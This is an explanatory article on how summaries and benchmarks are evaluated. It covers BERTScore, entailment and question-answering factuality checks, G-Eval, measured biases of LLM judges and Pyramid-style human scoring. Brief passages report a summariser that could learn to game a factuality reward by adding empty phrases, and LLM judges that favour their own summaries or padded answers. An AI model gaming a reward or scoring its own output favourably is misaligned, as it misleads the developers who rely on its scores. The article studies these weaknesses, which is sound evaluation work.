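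By contrast, the safety benchmarks that shared a label often disagreed, perhaps because a word like "bias" covers several different things. Some benchmarks also agreed more closely with others in the same format than with others on the same subject. The widely used BBQ test checks whether models fall back on stereotypes when they answer questions. Its accuracy score ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks, so a better score may partly reflect better reasoning. According to Desai and colleagues, it is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models.

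### What to ask of a new benchmark

- **What is it supposed to measure, and what does it leave out?** A score for "reasoning" is hard to interpret unless the designers define the word and report its parts separately.
- **Where did the items come from?** Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Its writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so the score won't predict how a model handles awkward ones.
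- **Did anyone use a model's errors to select them?** If so, find out which model, and be careful when comparing it or its close relatives with other systems.
- **What do simple baselines score?** These should include always giving the most common answer and, for tasks with several inputs, a model that sees only one of them.
- **Can a model fail for an unrelated reason?** About a fifth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed require a structured output format such as JSON, so a model may know the answer and still lose the point.
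- **How reliable are the labels?** The error rate limits the highest meaningful score. A human baseline also needs a description of who took the test and what training they had.
- **Can it separate the systems being compared?** Look for the number of test items, the margin of error and the gap between the leading systems.
- **Does it agree with other tests of the same ability?** If it ranks models more like tests of something else, its name may be wrong.
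- **Who maintains it?** Someone needs to correct errors, check for leaked items and decide when to replace or retire the test.

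## What replaced ROUGE for judging summaries

No single method has replaced ROUGE. The alternatives differ in what they compare a summary with, and the more reliable ones usually cost more. BERTScore still needs a reference summary, but it compares meanings rather than exact words. Factual-consistency checks compare the summary with its source. LLM judges, large language models prompted to grade a text, can assess almost any quality. Human raters are the most expensive option, and researchers have found ways to make their judgments more consistent.

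### BERTScore

In ROUGE, two words either match or they don't. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, replaced this with a degree of similarity:

1. A pre-trained model such as BERT turns each word of the candidate and the reference into a vector. The vector depends on the surrounding words, so "bank" has different vectors in "river bank" and "bank loan".
2. The program computes the cosine similarity of every reference word with every candidate word. This is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction, and lower the further apart they point.
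3. It matches each reference word with the most similar candidate word. The average of these similarities is the recall.
4. It then matches each candidate word with the most similar reference word, which gives the precision, and combines the two into F1.

For a reference of m words:

recall = (1/m) × Σ (highest similarity of each reference word to any candidate word)

The earlier reference was "the committee approved the new budget on Tuesday", and the false candidate replaces "approved" with "rejected". If the seven shared words each have a similarity of 0.95 and "approved" has a similarity of 0.80 to "rejected", recall and precision are both (7 × 0.95 + 0.80) / 8 = 0.93, so F1 is also 0.93. For "lawmakers passed a spending plan", plausible similarities such as 0.85 between "approved" and "passed" might give an F1 of about 0.7.

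These similarities are invented, but they show that BERTScore fixes only part of ROUGE's problem. It gives substantial credit to the paraphrase, which has a ROUGE score of zero, but still scores the false sentence higher.

"Approved" and "rejected" have similar vectors because opposites tend to appear in similar contexts. *Sentiment-Aware Measure (SAM) for Evaluating Sentiment Transfer by Machine Translation Systems* (2021) gives the example of a translation that gets a BERTScore of 0.85 despite having "anger" where the reference has "happiness". In *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021), the average scores of translations with one error that distorted the sentiment were within 3 points of those with one harmless error. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) describes experiments in which BERT-based metrics also gave negated sentences fairly high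 scores.

An optional setting, off by default, gives rare words more weight, so "approved" counts for more than "the". Using it would lower the false sentence's score somewhat.

A BERTScore of 0.85 is also hard to interpret without a baseline, because even unrelated sentences can score well above zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore offer a rescaled version, in which b is the average score of randomly paired sentences:

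rescaled score = (score − b) / (1 − b)

Rescaling doesn't change the order of the systems, but a rescaled score can't be compared with a raw one.

Zhang and colleagues validated BERTScore on translation and image captioning, but not on summaries. Deutsch and colleagues found that it ranked SummEval's systems by relevance much better than ROUGE-1 did. Its advantage on individual summaries is small, and it does worse than ROUGE-1 on factual consistency. So BERTScore is a reasonable substitute for ROUGE when systems paraphrase a lot, but not a way to check their summaries for factual consistency.

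### Checking a summary against its source

An entailment check treats factual consistency as natural language inference, with the article as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis. If the article says that the committee approved the budget, it doesn't entail a summary that says the committee rejected it, so that summary should get a low score.

Articles are much longer than the premises in most NLI data, so a method called SummaC splits the article and the summary into sentences. An NLI model estimates the probability that each article sentence entails each summary sentence. SummaC keeps the highest probability for each summary sentence and averages these. The method can fail when a summary sentence combines facts from several parts of the article.

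In a question-answering check, one model picks phrases from the summary, such as "Tuesday", and writes a question with each phrase as its answer. A second model answers the same questions from the article, and the program compares its answers with the phrases. For the false candidate, one question might be "When did the committee reject the budget?" The second model should find no answer in the article, but it may overlook the verb and reply "Tuesday", and the check would then miss the error.

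*TRUE* (2022), whose name is a homage to GLUE, compares 12 metrics on 11 datasets of texts that people had labelled as consistent or inconsistent with a source. The measure is AUROC multiplied by 100, so guessing scores 50. PAWS, one of the datasets, contains sentence pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning:

| Method | Average of nine datasets | SummEval | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
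| Entailment, whole text | 81.5 | 80.5 | 86.4 |
| Entailment, sentence by sentence (SummaC) | 81.4 | 81.7 | 88.2 |
| Question answering (Q²) | 80.7 | 78.8 | 89.7 |
| BERTScore, compared with the source | 71.4 | 77.2 | 77.5 |
| Shared words (F1) | 63.8 | 61.4 | 51.1 |
| First three combined | 86.0 | 82.9 | 91.2 |

(The average leaves out two datasets because SummaC's NLI model had trained on related data.)

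The PAWS results suggest that the larger models in these checks mostly avoid the word-overlap shortcut that McCoy and colleagues found in BERT. The whole-text check graded newer models using an 11-billion-parameter model trained on Adversarial NLI, a dataset that people wrote to fool older models.

All three leading methods got worse when the source was longer than about 200 words. They also missed small errors in otherwise accurate text. For example, one article reported that police had questioned a French politician and his wife over claims that she was paid for fake work, but the summary said the claims were that she "worked illegally". Most of the generated questions still had matching answers, so the average score was high. Using the lowest score instead would catch more such errors, but would also flag more good summaries.

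### How factuality scores go wrong

In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) tested whether scores respond to facts or to wording by adding phrases with no factual content, such as "the document discusses", to summaries. This raised the scores of several metrics by 0.10 to 0.15 on a scale of 0 to 1, about as much as correcting a real error did. In an extreme case, the score for a claim that water has "structural memory" rose from 0.005 to 0.49. A developer who used such a metric as a training reward would risk teaching the summariser to add these phrases.

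GPT-4o mini, prompted to rate consistency, was much harder to fool, but it sometimes relied on information from its training instead of the source. Ramprasad and Wallace gave it articles altered to support a false claim. In 3.1% of cases, it gave a higher score to a true summary that contradicted the article than to a false one that matched it. With unaltered articles, it scored the unsupported summary higher only 0.2% of the time. This weakness matters most for fiction, recent news and documents that contain mistakes.

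Summaries of long documents remain difficult to judge. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) changed summaries in seven ways that preserved their meaning and found that six common metrics often scored the equivalent versions differently.

LLM judges also miss many errors in hard cases. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) tested them on summaries of 75 articles chosen because automatic detectors had disagreed about them. GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on good and bad summaries) of 79.5%, and Llama 3.1 8B had 60.8%. Guessing would get 50%. The judges would probably score higher on ordinary articles.

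A developer must also decide whether a correct statement counts as an error when the source doesn't support it. A science journalist, for example, may explain a term using facts that the research paper leaves out, and a check against the paper alone treats that explanation as unsupported. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), human-written summaries on science news scored below the models' average when only the source counted as evidence, but not when outside sources counted too. For legal or medical summaries, it is usually safer to count only the source.

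### LLM judges and G-Eval

An LLM judge needs no reference summary and can assess fluency or coherence as well as facts. G-Eval, which Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, introduced, is an influential procedure of this kind:

1. The developer writes a prompt that describes the task and defines one quality, such as coherence, on a scale of 1 to 5.
2. The model writes its own list of evaluation steps, such as identifying the article's main points and checking whether the summary presents them in a logical order.
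3. The model receives the prompt, the steps, the article and the summary, and outputs a score.
4. The program averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability that the model gives to each.

score = Σ p(s) × s, for s from 1 to 5

The last step reduces ties, which are common because models nearly always answer with whole numbers, and often the same one. GPT-4's probabilities weren't available at the time, so the team sampled 20 answers for each summary. If eight of these were 3, ten were 4 and two were 5, the score would be 0.4 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.1 × 5 = 3.7.

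The summary-level Spearman correlations with SummEval's expert ratings were:

| Metric | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| BERTScore | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| UniEval | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| G-Eval with GPT-3.5 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| G-Eval with GPT-4 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

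(UniEval is a smaller model that its developers trained to evaluate text.)

G-Eval with GPT-4 agreed with the experts far better than ROUGE did on every quality. Most of the benefit came from the model itself, since removing the evaluation steps lowered the average correlation only from 0.514 to 0.500. (The four figures in the table actually average 0.54, so the published average may contain an error.)

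ROUGE does better at system level, where *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* (2023) reports correlations of 0.51 to 0.74 for ROUGE-1 on SummEval. The study also found that rewording the judge's prompt could change its system-level correlations considerably, so prompts need validation just as metrics do.

### How good current judges are

Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues tested five models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, as judges of summaries of novels, research, news and EU laws. Each judge ranked six summaries of the same source, one by a person and five by the models. Kendall's τ between the judge's ranking and the human ranking was between 0.61 and 0.78, depending on the judge and the quality being judged. The judges chose the same summary as most human raters in 72% to 84% of pairs.

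These results are much better than G-Eval's, but the tests differ. The team admitted only raters who agreed with experts, which makes the human rankings more consistent and easier to predict. Five of the 15 pairs included the human-written summary, which people usually preferred, so agreement may be lower on pairs of model summaries.

Small open models are less reliable. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) had 17 models with up to 14 billion parameters rate SummEval's summaries. The models' combined quality estimates correlated at 0.37 with those from all the human raters. Estimates from the seven largest models correlated at 0.69 with those from the experts alone. Ratings of factual consistency were the least predictable, even after Cong and colleagues adjusted for each summary's quality and each judge's strictness. A judge that rates overall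 quality well may therefore not check facts well.

Like other metrics, judges can be more accurate about systems than about single summaries. In *CourtPressGER* (2025), a study of press releases about German court decisions, a judge's scores ranked ten model configurations almost exactly as people did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.94. The human evaluation was small, and the study doesn't show that the judge could separate two nearly equal systems.

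### Measured biases of LLM judges

A language model's verdict can change with the order in which it sees the texts. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested this by showing judges two chatbot answers, then showing them again in the opposite order. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, and GPT-3.5 in 46%. The usual remedy is to run both orders and count a win only if the verdicts agree.

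Length can also mislead a judge. The same study took 23 answers that contained lists and added a reworded copy of each list, which made the answers longer without adding information. GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version in 91% of cases and GPT-4 in 9%. Both experiments used chatbot answers and 2023 models, so the percentages don't carry over to current judges of summaries. A developer can easily repeat the experiments by swapping or padding a few dozen summaries.

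Language models used as judges may give higher scores to text that resembles their own. G-Eval with GPT-4 scored GPT-3.5's summaries higher on average than human-written ones, even when human raters had preferred the human-written summaries. The difference was less than a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, and the human raters had agreed little with one another on these summaries.

The 2026 study offers better evidence. When four other models compared GPT-5.4's summaries with people's, the people's summaries led by 0.02 points on coherence. Adding GPT-5.4's own ratings put its summaries ahead by 0.13. Since GPT-5.4 was only one of five judges, this 0.15-point shift in the average means that it favoured its own summaries by about 0.75 points more than the other judges did. People's summaries still led on informativeness and faithfulness with all five judges, so the bias mattered mainly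 where the summaries were already close.

*From XAI to Stories* (2026) lists the common precautions, including random ordering and judges from a different model family than the system under test.

A model used as a judge can also give different answers to the same question. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) asked three open models whether summaries were consistent with their sources, running each prompt three times. Krippendorff's alpha between runs, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.63 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen3 32B. Taking the majority answer from three runs raised accuracy by 1 to 3 points. Turning off random sampling made the answers repeatable but slightly less accurate.

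### Human evaluation, fact by fact

Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau introduced the Pyramid method in 2004. It is based on the idea that two careful people are more likely to agree on whether a summary mentions a specific fact, such as that the committee approved a budget, than on whether it deserves a 3 or a 4 for relevance.

Annotators first break several reference summaries into small facts. Each fact's weight is the number of references that contain it. Suppose there are four references:

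| Fact | Weight | "lawmakers passed a spending plan" | "the committee rejected the new budget on Tuesday" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The committee approved a budget | 4 | Yes | No |
| The approval came on Tuesday | 2 | No | No |
| The budget is new | 1 | No | Yes |
| **Total** | **7** | **4** | **1** |

A common version of the score divides the total by the highest total possible for a summary with as many facts as an average reference. If an average reference has three facts, the paraphrase scores 4/7 and the false sentence 1/7. ROUGE-1 recall ranks the false sentence above the paraphrase.

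The method measures coverage, so a summary that includes every important fact and an invented one can still score well. Matching facts across references also takes skilled work. Later versions are simpler. LitePyramid (2019) has crowdworkers check a sample of the facts and skips the merging and weighting. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2023) uses facts from a single reference, and agreement among its annotators reached an alpha of about 0.75. SummEval's experts came close to that only after reconsidering their disagreements, although the two studies used different measures and data.

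Small units also help when people check summaries for errors. In *LongEval* (2023), Krishna and colleagues had annotators judge long summaries either as a whole or phrase by phrase. Judging phrase by phrase reduced the standard deviation between annotators' faithfulness scores from 18.5 to 6.8 points. Judging only half the phrases gave nearly the same ranking of summaries as judging all of them (τ = 0.89).

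The method still takes considerable work. With 100 articles, ten facts per article, two systems and three raters, people must make 6,000 yes-or-no judgments. At 15 seconds each, those take 25 hours, not counting the time to write the 1,000 facts. The facts can be reused for later systems, but each new system needs another 3,000 judgments.

Selecting raters carefully can also improve consistency. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues tested 787 candidates against expert ratings and kept 167. Agreement among the final raters ranged from 0.70 to 0.84. Some of this agreement comes from the selection itself, because the team also removed raters who later diverged from the others. Such screening excludes careless work, but it can also exclude reasonable minority opinions.

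### Why papers still report ROUGE

Researchers mostly use the newer metrics alongside ROUGE rather than in place of it. *References Matter* found ROUGE in 79% of recent summarisation papers and BERTScore in 44%. The count included some papers without experiments, so the shares among papers that test systems are slightly higher.

Researchers still often choose metrics out of habit. *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (2024) examined 110 papers from 2023 on all kinds of text generation and counted 634 uses of automatic metrics, including 92 of ROUGE and 40 of BERTScore. The papers gave no reason for 77% of the uses, and the only reason they gave for another 10% was that they were following earlier work. They justified only five uses by the metric's agreement with human judgments.

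ROUGE scores also stay reproducible. If a company changes or withdraws the model behind an LLM judge, nobody can reproduce the judge's old scores. It is therefore reasonable to report ROUGE for comparison with older papers, if any claim of better summaries has other evidence to support it.

### Choosing a method

| Purpose | Method | Precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Quick regression test after a code change | ROUGE or BERTScore on a fixed set of articles | Keep the package and settings the same. Read some summaries if the score drops sharply. |
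| Comparison of close systems | LLM judge that sees both summaries, with human ratings of a sample | Use a judge from another model family, both orders and several runs. Check that the two systems' summaries are of similar length. |
| Check for false statements | Entailment check and LLM judge, both given the source | Have a person review the flagged summaries and a random sample of the others. Test long documents separately. |
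| Release decision | Trained people who check coverage and errors fact by fact | Use documents like those in the intended application, and include subject experts for medical or legal text. |
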